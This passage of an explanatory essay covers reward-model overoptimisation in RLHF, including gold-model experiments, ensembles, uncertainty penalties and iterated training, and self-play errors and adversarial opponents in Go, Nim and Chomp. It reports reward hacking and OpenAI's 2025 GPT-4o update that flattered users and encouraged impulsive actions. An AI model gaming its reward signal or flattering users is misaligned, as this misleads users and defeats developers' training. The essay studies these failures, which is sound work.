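The gold-model experiment defines the true objective as whatever the gold model scores highly, which can differ from what is correct. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a proxy with 12 million parameters selects the answer it scores highest out of n. With n = 10 it selects the correct answer, "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With n between 100 and 1,000 it selects a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000 it selects a definition of a pothole, which has a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer.

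Single prompts are noisy, and the published curves average over many of them. But the curves can't show errors like this one, because the experiment treats the gold model's mistakes as the truth. Gao and colleagues also note that their set-up leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they actually want. For instance, a person may prefer an answer that only appears to do what they asked.

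Lambert describes Anthropic's version of this experiment, which uses human comparisons. The company split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimised a language model against one and scored it with both. Comparing the scores reveals errors specific to one half of the data, but a bias shared by all the human labels would affect both reward models.

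### Preference data and the KL budget

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how a and b depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. The true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a random fraction p of the answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

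σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Nothing is known about the others, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, which gives the limit from data. The KL limit is similar because a budget of K is enough to select about the best of e^K answers. For the best of n = 1,000 answers, the KL bound is 3.44σ, and a judge who never erred would gain 3.24σ.

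The smaller term sets the limit, so Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows like log(pM). A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. For best-of-n, whose KL divergence is close to log n − 1, this means increasing n in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The same formula implies that extra comparisons soon bring little benefit. As the number of comparisons, M, grows from 600 to 300,000, √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. A developer would need about 130 billion comparisons to double the value reached at 600.

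The bound describes the best possible use of the data, where the proxy equals the average true reward given the comparisons. In that case, more optimisation eventually stops helping but never hurts. Real reward models fall short of this ideal, and the theory does not quantify the gap.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 8,192 answers for each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest average gold score reached at any n. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

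However, log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the two fits are too close to tell apart. The square root did fit the larger proxies better when the labels were free of noise. The tests also cover only the height of the peak, not whether the best budget grows like log(pM).

The datasets grew by adding prompts, from 2 in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest, with 300 comparisons for each prompt. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues also used no human labels, and they approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting the sampled answers.

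### Ensembles

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging several of them should cancel some of the error. For J models whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of the average has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance only falls to 0.6 of a single model's, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.5.

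*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) estimates that four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. By the formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth fewer than two independent ones. The four models may be worth more than estimated, because their errors were measured against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge looks like an error that all four share. According to the paper's summary of earlier work, Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking, but that some errors survive because every member makes them.

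Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles on school mathematics problems, which have checkable answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and up to five reward models chose among them. On 120 test problems, using the average score of all five selected a correct answer 10.0% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than the average for single models (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). A perfect judge choosing from the same answers would have been correct 36.7% of the time.

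Taking the lowest of the five scores, penalising disagreement or weighting the models by their correlations gave 10.8%, which is not clearly different from the plain average. The test is small, and the language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt. Still, the result agrees with the theory, because the ensemble reduced how much scores were overstated much more clearly than it improved the choice of answers.

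Disagreement between reward models does not reveal the errors they share. If five models all overrate long answers by one point, their scores are the same as they would be if the models were accurate and long answers really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, no analysis of the scores can distinguish these two situations without outside evidence.

### Uncertainty penalties

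Many proposals lower the reward wherever the reward model seems unsure. Hahami and colleagues show that the common rules are special cases of one formula. If an ensemble gives an answer several scores r, the cautious reward is

−β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

The formula gives the plain average of the scores when β is very large and the lowest score when β is close to zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it reduces to the mean minus variance/(2β), which justifies the common rule of subtracting a multiple of the variance.

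The variance rule can go wrong when the models' scores fall into separate groups. Suppose eight models give an answer 2 points and two give it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56. With β = 0.25, the full formula gives −1.6, but the variance rule gives −3.9, which is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, where finer details of the distribution are hard to estimate. With five models, even the estimate of the variance has a typical error of 71%. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it does not show which rule produces better language models.

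Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train one reward model to predict a range of scores instead of a single score. They aim to fix a weakness in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation.

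In an example from Pan and colleagues, a user asks for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, but a long, repetitive one scores 20 and raises the average of the four answers to 9. After rescaling, the repetitive answer gets +1.66 and the good one gets −0.15, so training makes the good answer less likely. Their method shrinks the adjustment for any answer whose predicted range is wide, which would bring the adjustment for the repetitive answer close to zero.

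Pan and colleagues' uncertainty estimates identify the more reliable scores. On HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, they kept the half of the test answers with the narrowest uncertainty ranges. The predicted scores explained 54% of the variation in ratings for that half, compared with 40% for a half chosen by an ensemble and 36% for a half chosen at random. These results measure prediction on ordinary held-out answers, and Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of policy training to future work. They calibrate the ranges on data like the training data, so the guarantee of accuracy may fail on the unfamiliar answers that optimisation produces.

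### Refreshed reward models

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the optimised model's own answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same, the gains add up to

R = d(a − b × log d + b × log k)

With k rounds, the extra gain over a single round is b × d × log k. The peak is also k times further out and k times as high, because every round can repeat the gain of the first. The gain cannot keep growing with k for ever, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became short enough.

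*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tests iterated RLHF in AlpacaFarm, a simulated benchmark for this kind of training. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but the gains in performance also shrank. Restarting each round from the original language model was robust but limited how far optimisation could go. Policies that started in other ways often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even as the reward models improved.

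### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and that a GPT-4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the model more agreeable. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quoted here from a forum copy, OpenAI admitted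 that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the formal evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and trial results and completed the release on 25 April. After seeing how the model behaved, it changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about a day.

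The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on what users liked in the moment. They shared an error, as ensemble members can, so their agreement made the update look safer than it was. The gold-model experiment does not cover this kind of failure, in which the ratings were real human judgements but did not capture what OpenAI wanted from the model.

It is uncertain how much of the change came from the ratings. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, blames a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, and gives no figures for reward or quality during training. Lambert's intuition is that reinforcement learning will always optimise whichever objective is easiest to improve. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

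## Where self-play leaves the value network wrong

Self-play updates a value network much as new comparisons update a reward model, because every game adds a result for positions that the current network's choices led to. The network can still be wrong about positions that never occur in self-play, and about positions that occur often if the games never include the decisive move.

### Overrated positions and who can enter them

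Suppose position X is lost for White, but the value network rates it at +0.6 for White. When White can move to X, its search favours doing so. If Black finds the refutation every time, White's losses correct the estimate. If Black finds it in only 30% of games and White wins the rest, the average target is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the estimate settles at 0.4 although the true value is −1.

Now suppose only Black can move to X. Both sides use the same network, so Black's search also rates X as good for White, and Black plays something else. No game reaches X, so the estimate stays near +0.6 unless training on other positions shifts it.

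The error also affects the earlier position Y, which is lost for White too because Black could move to X. In self-play Black never does, so White usually wins from Y, and each win gives Y the target +1. White may enter Y thousands of times, and the estimate for Y only rises.

Self-play tends to correct the value network when it overrates a position for the player who can enter it, but not when it underrates the position for that player. Suppose the network underrates Black's chances in a position that Black can enter, and so overrates White's. An outside opponent who does not share the network's judgement can play Black, enter the position and win. Researchers therefore search for such positions by training an opponent against a fixed program.

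### Low priors, few visits and no games

The search itself makes it hard for self-play to stumble on X. In each simulation, it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value the search has found after the move, P is the move's prior, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to all moves from the position, and c is a constant. An unvisited move has no average, so this example sets its Q to 0.

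Suppose c = 1.5 and the favourite move has a prior of 0.9 and an average value of 0.5. Another move wins outright, but its prior is 0.001. By the formula, the winning move gets its first visit after about 113,000 simulations, while AlphaZero runs about 800. If its prior were 0.05, it would get its first visit after about 80.

After 800 simulations the winning move has no visits, so the search distribution π gives it a probability of zero. Training pulls the policy towards π, so the next network gives the move an even lower prior. No self-play game includes the move, so the value network receives no results from the positions after it. If a later search tries the move once, the network has to estimate the value without having trained on those results, and a low estimate sends the search to other moves.

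Over millions of training games, random noise in the priors will probably lead the agent to try a single neglected move sometimes. The noise helps much less when a refutation needs several unlikely moves in a row. If each of five moves has a 1% chance of being played, the full sequence appears once in 10 billion games, and KataGo's main run had 4.2 million. Some developers therefore start some of their training games from unusual positions.

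### Forgotten skills

A program can also lose a skill. Once both sides have learned to avoid a line of play, positions from that line drop out of KataGo's training window, but training keeps changing the weights that the network uses for every position. The network may then forget how to answer that line, and the loss doesn't show up in self-play because neither side plays the line.

*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) reports a pattern of this kind in a version of rock-paper-scissors. Under naive self-play, where an agent trains only against its latest version, almost all the saved versions alternated between beating and losing to one another. As a group, they did better than the versions from two more elaborate training schemes, because the cycle soon passes through rock, paper and scissors. The group therefore had all the necessary skills, although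 the latest version alone did not. The game is tiny and both players move at once, so the result is weak evidence of how often a Go program forgets.

### The assumptions behind convergence proofs

These failures seem to contradict proofs that self-play ends in unbeatable play. The proofs concern a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy is unexploitable, meaning that even an opponent who knows it completely cannot push its result below the game's optimal value.

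*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states that self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess and Go. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that this requires the successive policies to settle down. In the idealised self-play it studies, each new policy is a best response to the opponent's previous policy, meaning that no other policy would do better against it. If these policies settle, they form an equilibrium, but they may never settle, even when both players see everything.

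A two-move game shows why. White opens with L or R, Black replies, and the game ends. Black has one winning and one losing reply to each opening, so Black can always win. If Black answers R correctly and L wrongly, White's best response is to open with L. Black's best response is then to correct its answer to L, but its answer to R can be anything, since this White never plays R. If Black's answer to R becomes wrong, White switches to R. Black then corrects its answer to R and may start answering L wrongly again, and the cycle can go on for ever.

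The cycle stops if Black's policy is also correct after openings that the current White never plays. Game theorists call such a policy subgame perfect, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* traces its counter-example to best responses that are never subgame perfect. An exact solver can meet this condition by working through every position, but self-play training does little to make a network meet it in positions outside the games it plays.

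In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player avoids the cycle by responding to the average of the opponent's past behaviour. In the two-move game, White's average soon includes both openings, so a best response has to answer both correctly. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016), the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) adds that the exploitability of the average falls to zero, but can do so slowly.

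This guarantee applies to the average policy over the whole history. In rock-paper-scissors, the average policy approaches one third for each move, while the latest policy may always play rock and lose every game to paper. An AlphaZero-style program plays with its latest network, which is trained on a window of recent games, so the guarantee does not cover it.

The proofs also assume each round of training finds a best response or comes close to one. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that learning can stall even in games without cycles, because training gets stuck in a local minimum or the network cannot represent a better policy. KataGo can therefore be exploitable without contradicting any theorem about self-play.

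### Do stronger players beat weaker ones consistently?

Play is non-transitive when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Naive self-play handles such cycles badly because it only requires each new version to beat recent ones. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that this matters less as players improve. It pictures a game as a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents the amount of cyclic play. In games that people enjoy, the shape is widest at middling strength and narrows as strength increases, because strong players have fewer weaknesses of style to exploit.

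Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle is extremely wide. In their construction, two Go strategies use their early moves to identify themselves to each other. Each places stones on its own half of the board, where 180 points can be filled in 180! different orders, enough to encode more than 1,000 bits. A fixed table then determines which strategy should win, and the other resigns. The table can contain any set of results, including one in which 2^1000 strategies form a single cycle.

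Nobody would play these strategies seriously, and their existence does not prove that the top is narrow. Czarnecki and colleagues' evidence for that comes from experiments with about 1,000 search programs for each of several games, including Go on a 3 by 3 board. The programs varied in search depth and random seed, and some tried to lose. The researchers repeatedly found the mix of strategies that no remaining strategy could beat on average, and set the strategies in that mix aside as a group. The groups were largest at middling strength and shrank towards the top, although even the best 3 by 3 Go programs formed groups of more than one.

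A further simulation modelled training against a fixed number of past strategies. Each step replaced the oldest with the weakest strategy that beat the group on average. Training cycled when the group was small, but above a critical size it almost always reached the strongest strategies. A group of one, as in naive self-play, was enough only in an artificial game without cycles.

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds a similar pattern of cyclic play in records of human chess games. *JiangJun* (2023) also finds it in online games of xiangqi (Chinese chess), where it was strongest in the middle of the rating range.

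Wang and colleagues contrast their results with this claim. Their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, any professional would beat the amateurs they describe, and those amateurs beat the adversary, which completes a cycle. In the simplest model by Czarnecki and colleagues, every strategy on a higher level beats every strategy on a lower one, so no program in this cycle can be on a higher level than the amateurs.

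The two findings are compatible because they concern different opponents. The sampled programs and the human players were trying to play well in general, or in some cases to lose. None had learned to beat one particular program, and a sample without such opponents would miss the cycles they create. It is also possible that play becomes transitive close to perfection and that KataGo is further from it than its record suggests. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warn that reinforcement learning may find weak strategies that happen to beat the current opponent. In either case, a program with a long record of wins against strong players may still lose to a weak one.

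### Nim

In Go, researchers can seldom tell whether the value network is wrong because it lacked training games or because the right rule is hard for it to learn. They can separate these causes better in a game with a known solution, where a solver can check every answer.

One such game is Nim. Two players take turns removing counters from piles. On each turn a player takes one or more counters from a single pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The nim-sum shows who is winning. To find it, write each pile in binary, as a sum of fours, twos and ones, and check whether each column contains an odd or even number of 1s. For piles of 3, 4 and 5:

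| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 (even) | 1 (odd) | 2 (even) |

An odd column counts as 1 and an even column as 0, so the nim-sum is 010 in binary, or 2. If the nim-sum is not zero, the player to move can win by making it zero. Here only the twos column is odd, and only the pile of 3 has a 1 in that column. Reducing that pile to 1 leaves 1, 4 and 5, which makes every column even.

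Any move from a nim-sum of zero changes exactly one pile, so it makes at least one column odd. From any other nim-sum, some move makes every column even. A player who keeps restoring zero eventually takes the last counter, since the empty board also has a nim-sum of zero.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. In an impartial game such as Nim, unlike in chess or Go, both players have the same moves available. The journal *Machine Learning* published the work in 2026 (Queen Mary University of London, *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws*, 2026).

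The starting boards had five, six or seven piles, with 1 counter in the first pile, 3 in the second, 5 in the third and so on. The network was an LSTM, which reads its input as a sequence. Its value output counted as correct if it had the right sign.

| Piles | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Accuracy of the value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Over 60% |
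| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50% |

The policy's highest-rated move was correct far more often than a random move on five piles, but hardly more often on seven. The program still kept getting better at beating its earlier versions, although progress on seven piles almost stopped after about 420 rounds of training. The training losses also kept falling. A developer could not have told from either measure that the network had failed to learn the rule.

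The value accuracies are less informative than they look. By direct count, the player to move is winning in 90% of the five-pile positions and about 94% of the seven-pile ones. If the test counted all positions equally, a network that rated every position as won would match the 90% accuracy for five piles and easily beat the 50% accuracy for seven. The policy results are better evidence that the network had not learned the nim-sum.

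### Parity and noisy labels

Computing each column of the nim-sum is a parity problem, which means determining whether a count is odd or even. Parity is hard for neural networks to learn from examples because changing any one bit of the input reverses the answer. Part of a Go or chess board usually gives some indication of who is winning. Zhou and Riis point out that in an impartial game, hiding a small part of the position can leave the rest uncorrelated with the result.

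Wrong labels make the problem worse. In Go, the errors partly average out over similar positions. In Nim, the position with heaps of 1, 4 and 5 is lost for the player to move, but every position one move away is won for the player to move, so averaging over neighbouring positions cannot correct a wrong label. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier finding that a modest share of wrong labels reduced networks to guessing on parity problems of moderate length.

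To separate the effect of the network from that of the training loop, Zhou and Riis replaced the network in five-pile Nim with lookup tables that store a policy and a value for each position. The table's top-rated move was correct about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the network's. Zhou and Riis conclude that the main problem is the network's difficulty with parity. However, the table was still wrong about a fifth of the time. Because a table can store any answer, however irregular the rule, those errors must come from the self-play data or the way training used it. The table's value estimates were also no more accurate than the network's.

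The table experiment covered only the smallest board. On seven piles, about 500 rounds of 100 games with 16 moves each would produce 800,000 positions, but many would be repeats, so the program would not see all 645,120 possible positions. This missing data may explain part of its failure on that board. The program could have handled unseen positions if it had known the rule, but it did not.

In another control, each player could take counters only from their own piles. The best plan is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. This shows that the training code worked, but not that parity caused the difficulty, because the new rule is much simpler in every respect.

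### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the standard starting position against any opponent, often by steering the game into familiar positions. An expert finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach.

In their example, the board has one pile of 2 counters and 100 piles of 1. The winning first move is to take both counters from the pile of 2. After that, each turn removes one pile of 1, so all moves are equivalent and the first player takes the last counter. A program can become a champion by memorising that first move. To be an expert, it must also play correctly when the pile of 2 remains and some of the others are gone, which requires knowing whether the number of remaining piles is odd or even.

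The trained programs show the same contrast. On the standard five-pile board, the policy gave the winning first move a prior of 97.9%, but on a board of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave a losing move a prior of 97.4%. The only winning move there is to take seven counters from the pile of 9. A search of about 4 million simulations gave that move 0.00021% of its visits, or about nine.

Zhou and Riis argue that the policy misdirected the search, but the value network was probably wrong as well. It correctly evaluated the policy's favoured move as losing, and it also gave low values to the moves with the next-highest priors. If it had evaluated the position after the winning move as won, a single visit to that move would have led the search to visit it many more times.

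More search corrected some errors. In one six-pile position, the policy's four highest-probability moves all lost. The only winning move received 0.29% of the visits after 1,024 simulations, 53.7% after 65,536 and 99.1% after about 4 million. Training on six piles used 60 simulations per move, so the results of these deeper searches could not enter the training data.

On seven piles the program was not even a champion, because it failed to find a winning first move after about 4 million simulations. (One of the three moves that the paper lists as winning, taking seven counters from the pile of 9, actually loses. Taking three wins.)

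Zhou and Riis tested one main network design, which treats the order of the piles as meaningful although it has no effect on the result. They leave other designs to future work and do not claim to prove that AlphaZero cannot learn Nim. *NIM*, Queen Mary University of London's online demonstration of related work by Riis, suggests that the form of the input matters. A network given only the current board stays near chance, while one also given the previous board can learn to restore the nim-sum from what changed.

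### Connect Four and Chomp

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, ran a similar test on two more games, Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, together with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. Exact solvers, which the researchers call oracles, identify the best moves in both games.

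Kong and colleagues compared ordinary AlphaZero with a version that also learned from the oracle. The second version's training loss had an extra term that rewarded the policy for favouring the oracle's moves. The search and value targets worked as in ordinary AlphaZero. They did three training runs in each setting and took 60 complete games from them.

| | Connect Four | Chomp, 9 by 10 | Chomp, 10 by 11 |
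|---|---|---|---|
| Moves matching the oracle, ordinary AlphaZero | 78.5% | 60.9% | 47.4% |
| Moves matching the oracle, with oracle training | 84.9% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Games without a mistake, ordinary AlphaZero | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Games without a mistake, with oracle training | 0 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Correct in sampled positions, ordinary AlphaZero | 33 of 56 | 17 of 34 | 14 of 35 |
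| Correct in sampled positions, with oracle training | 43 of 56 | 34 of 34 | 29 of 35 |

The sampled positions come from random play. For Chomp, the percentages cover only winning positions, since a lost position has no best move. The Connect Four solver ranks faster wins and slower losses higher, so a slower winning move counts as a mistake. The 78.5% therefore probably understates how often AlphaZero chose a move that preserved the result under perfect play.

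In Chomp, ordinary AlphaZero made its first mistake on the opening move of every game on both rectangular boards. It often played correctly only towards the end, when few squares were left. On square boards, it made no mistakes in the games that Kong and colleagues show. The first player can win there by taking the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. On a 9 by 9 board, only 81 positions can follow that opening move. A program that learns just these positions can win whenever it moves first, so we can't tell from its wins whether it would play other positions correctly. Nobody knows a strategy this simple for rectangular boards in general.

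On the 10 by 11 board, the version with oracle training was closer to a champion than an expert. It won all 60 games without a mistake but chose wrongly in 6 of 35 sampled positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that perfect play may never reach such positions, so the program does not learn to handle them. On the 9 by 10 board, it chose correctly in every sampled position but made mistakes in 26 of 60 games, so results from a few dozen positions need caution.

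The oracle-trained network had the same design, so the failures of ordinary AlphaZero on the 10 by 11 board cannot come simply from a network that is unable to represent good play. The labels from self-play were too weak, at least within the length of these runs. But better labels also change which positions the program reaches, so the experiment does not separate the effect of wrong labels from that of games missing from training. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that it does not isolate the cause.

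They also measured how often self-play produces misleading results. In Connect Four, ordinary AlphaZero won from 117 of the 814 positions (14%) that the solver rated as lost, because its opponent failed to exploit the advantage. AlphaZero's training would label such positions as wins. In Chomp, the share was between 3% and 4%. Oracle training did not reliably reduce the share, which rose to 17% in Connect Four and 14% on the 9 by 10 Chomp board but fell to zero on the 10 by 11 board.

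Showing the network the last three boards did not help in Chomp, where agreement with the oracle fell to 48.3% on the smaller board and 46.3% on the larger one. A Nim move changes a single pile, so two successive boards show how the nim-sum changed, but a Chomp move can remove a large block and has no comparable local effect.

### From small games to Go

Neither study tested a Go program. Their training runs were also small, with 7,000 self-play games in each Chomp run and 14,000 in Connect Four, compared with 4.2 million in KataGo's main run. More training might have removed many of the mistakes, and Kong and colleagues warn against generalising beyond the two games they studied.

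Parity may matter much less in Go than in Nim. A network that sees most of a Go board can usually judge who is ahead, and programs that learn from self-play become very strong. Nim shows that self-play can fail when the result depends on an exact count, but we can't tell from Nim how much of Go depends on exact counts.

The nearest evidence about a strong program comes from chess. Zhou and Riis gave Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, an endgame built to imitate Nim. The program's policy gave a losing pawn move a prior of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%. The value network rated the winning move correctly, at a 90.3% chance of winning, and the search chose it almost at once. But in a position from a real game, the program missed a forced mate in five even after searching more than a million positions. These are selected examples, so they do not show how common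 such errors are.

Zhou and Riis connect their distinction between champions and experts to the attacks on KataGo. They define a champion as an agent that gets the best possible result against any opponent. By that definition, KataGo is not a champion either, because the adversary trained by Wang and colleagues beats it from the ordinary starting position. KataGo's usual opponents did not steer it into the positions it misjudges.

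The small games also cannot show whether KataGo misjudges those positions because it has seen too few of them or because its network cannot easily learn the right rule. A direct test is to add such positions to KataGo's training and see whether the errors disappear.

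## Training an opponent to find the errors

To add misjudged positions to a program's training, researchers first have to find them. One way is to train a second program solely to beat the first. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), using a simulated game in which a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. The blocker they trained never stands up, yet it wins 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. Its contorted posture makes the runner's policy choose bad movements. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time.

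### Best response and exploitability

The program under attack is the victim, ν, and its opponent is the adversary, α. Let u(α, ν) be the adversary's average result when the two play each other, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1. A best response b(ν) is an adversary that makes this average as high as possible:

u(b(ν), ν) = max over all α of u(α, ν)

Exploitability compares this result with v*, the adversary's average result when both sides play perfectly:

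exploitability of ν = u(b(ν), ν) − v*

A perfect player has an exploitability of zero. For a program that plays both sides of a game, Timbers and colleagues average its exploitability over the two sides.

In the two-move game from the discussion of self-play, for example, White opens with L or R, and Black has one winning reply to each, so White gets −1 under perfect play. If Black always answers R correctly but answers L correctly only 70% of the time, White's best response is to open with L every time, for an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Black's exploitability is therefore −0.4 − (−1) = 0.6, although White still loses most games.

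In self-play both players keep changing, but if researchers freeze the victim, only the adversary changes. Suppose the adversary's move leads to position s′. The victim replies with move r with probability π_ν(r | s′), and the rules determine the next position. Because these probabilities stay the same throughout training, the victim is effectively part of the adversary's environment. The game is then an ordinary single-player reinforcement-learning problem, and its optimal policy is a best response to the victim.

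Training rarely finds the optimal policy in a large game. But no adversary can do better than b(ν), so any adversary α that comes out of training gives a lower bound:

u(α, ν) − v* ≤ exploitability of ν

In the two-move game, a White player who opens with L only half the time averages −0.7, so Black's exploitability is at least 0.3. A failed attack gives no upper bound on exploitability, because a better adversary may exist.

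Nobody knows v* for full-sized Go with a given komi, but it averages zero if the players take each colour equally often. An adversary that wins a fraction w of its games then has an average score of w − (1 − w), so the victim's exploitability is at least 2w − 1. A 90% win rate gives a bound of 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. A win rate below 50% adds no information, because a copy of the victim would win half the games.

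### Approximate best response

Poker researchers have computed exact exploitability for a form of Texas hold'em with about 10^14 decision points. Go is far too large for this, so Timbers and colleagues approximate the best response instead. Their method trains a policy and value network much as AlphaZero does, but its tree search uses the victim's policy to choose the victim's moves.

In card games, the search also uses the victim's policy to infer the victim's hidden cards. Suppose a strong and a weak hand are equally likely, and the victim always raises with the strong one and raises a quarter of the time with the weak one. After a raise, the probability that the victim has the strong hand is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, so the search samples that hand 80% of the time. Go has no hidden information, so the search skips this step.

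Timbers and colleagues first checked the method in games small enough to calculate the best response exactly. They took an algorithm that gradually approaches equilibrium play and stopped it after ten iterations, which left errors to exploit. In seven such games, the trained adversary achieved between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact best-response value.

The checks also showed that exploitability does not measure how hard an error is to find. In Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, a player that always folds has an exploitability of 1, and a player produced by seven iterations of the equilibrium algorithm has an exploitability of 1.01. The second player was harder for the adversary to learn to exploit, although the adversary's final results against the two were almost the same.

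In large games the lower bound can be far below the true value. The adversary won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand against a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong no-limit Texas hold'em program. An older method designed for poker had won 4,020 against the original, but only when its users restricted it to checking or calling through the first two betting rounds. If the reconstruction is faithful, the adversary's winnings were less than a third of Slumbot's exploitability.

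The published chess results cover only games against a player that moves at random. The adversary achieved 90% of the assumed maximum, compared with 100% in Go, so the method may be less effective in chess even against very weak play.

Timbers and colleagues attacked two AlphaZero Go agents that used 800 simulations per move. The first agent's value network was trained on final results, as in the original AlphaZero, and the second's on estimates from 25 steps later in the game. The second agent was clearly stronger, losing only 23.25% of its games against the first. Yet the adversary won about 40% of its games against the stronger agent and about 20% against the weaker one. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the weaker agent was less exploitable, and warn that developers would miss this if they compared agents only by playing them against each other.

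However, both win rates are below 50%, so neither shows exploitability. They measure how well the adversary did after a certain amount of training, and more training might reverse their order.

The adversary did much better with a curriculum, in which the victim first used 1 simulation per move, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. The published text reports a win rate of around 90%, but Wang and colleagues read the accompanying plot as 90% against an agent without search and 65% against one with 800 simulations. The lower figure still shows that the agent is exploitable, though it gives a bound on exploitability of 0.3 instead of 0.8. The paper does not describe how the adversary wins, so readers cannot tell from it which positions the AlphaZero agents misjudge.

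It is also unclear whether these victims were superhuman, because DeepMind did not release the agents and nobody had tested them against people. Wang and colleagues compared them with other programs and estimated that an agent with 800 simulations played at a level between that of a top-300 human player and slightly above the best human.

### Victim-play

Wang and colleagues developed a similar attack on KataGo at about the same time. They call the training method victim-play because the adversary learns from games against a frozen victim instead of games against itself. The adversary trains only on positions where it is to move, so that it learns to exploit the victim rather than imitate it.

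The attack needs what Wang and colleagues call grey-box access, which means the adversary can run the victim's network on any position but cannot read its weights. Anyone with a working copy of a Go program has at least this access.

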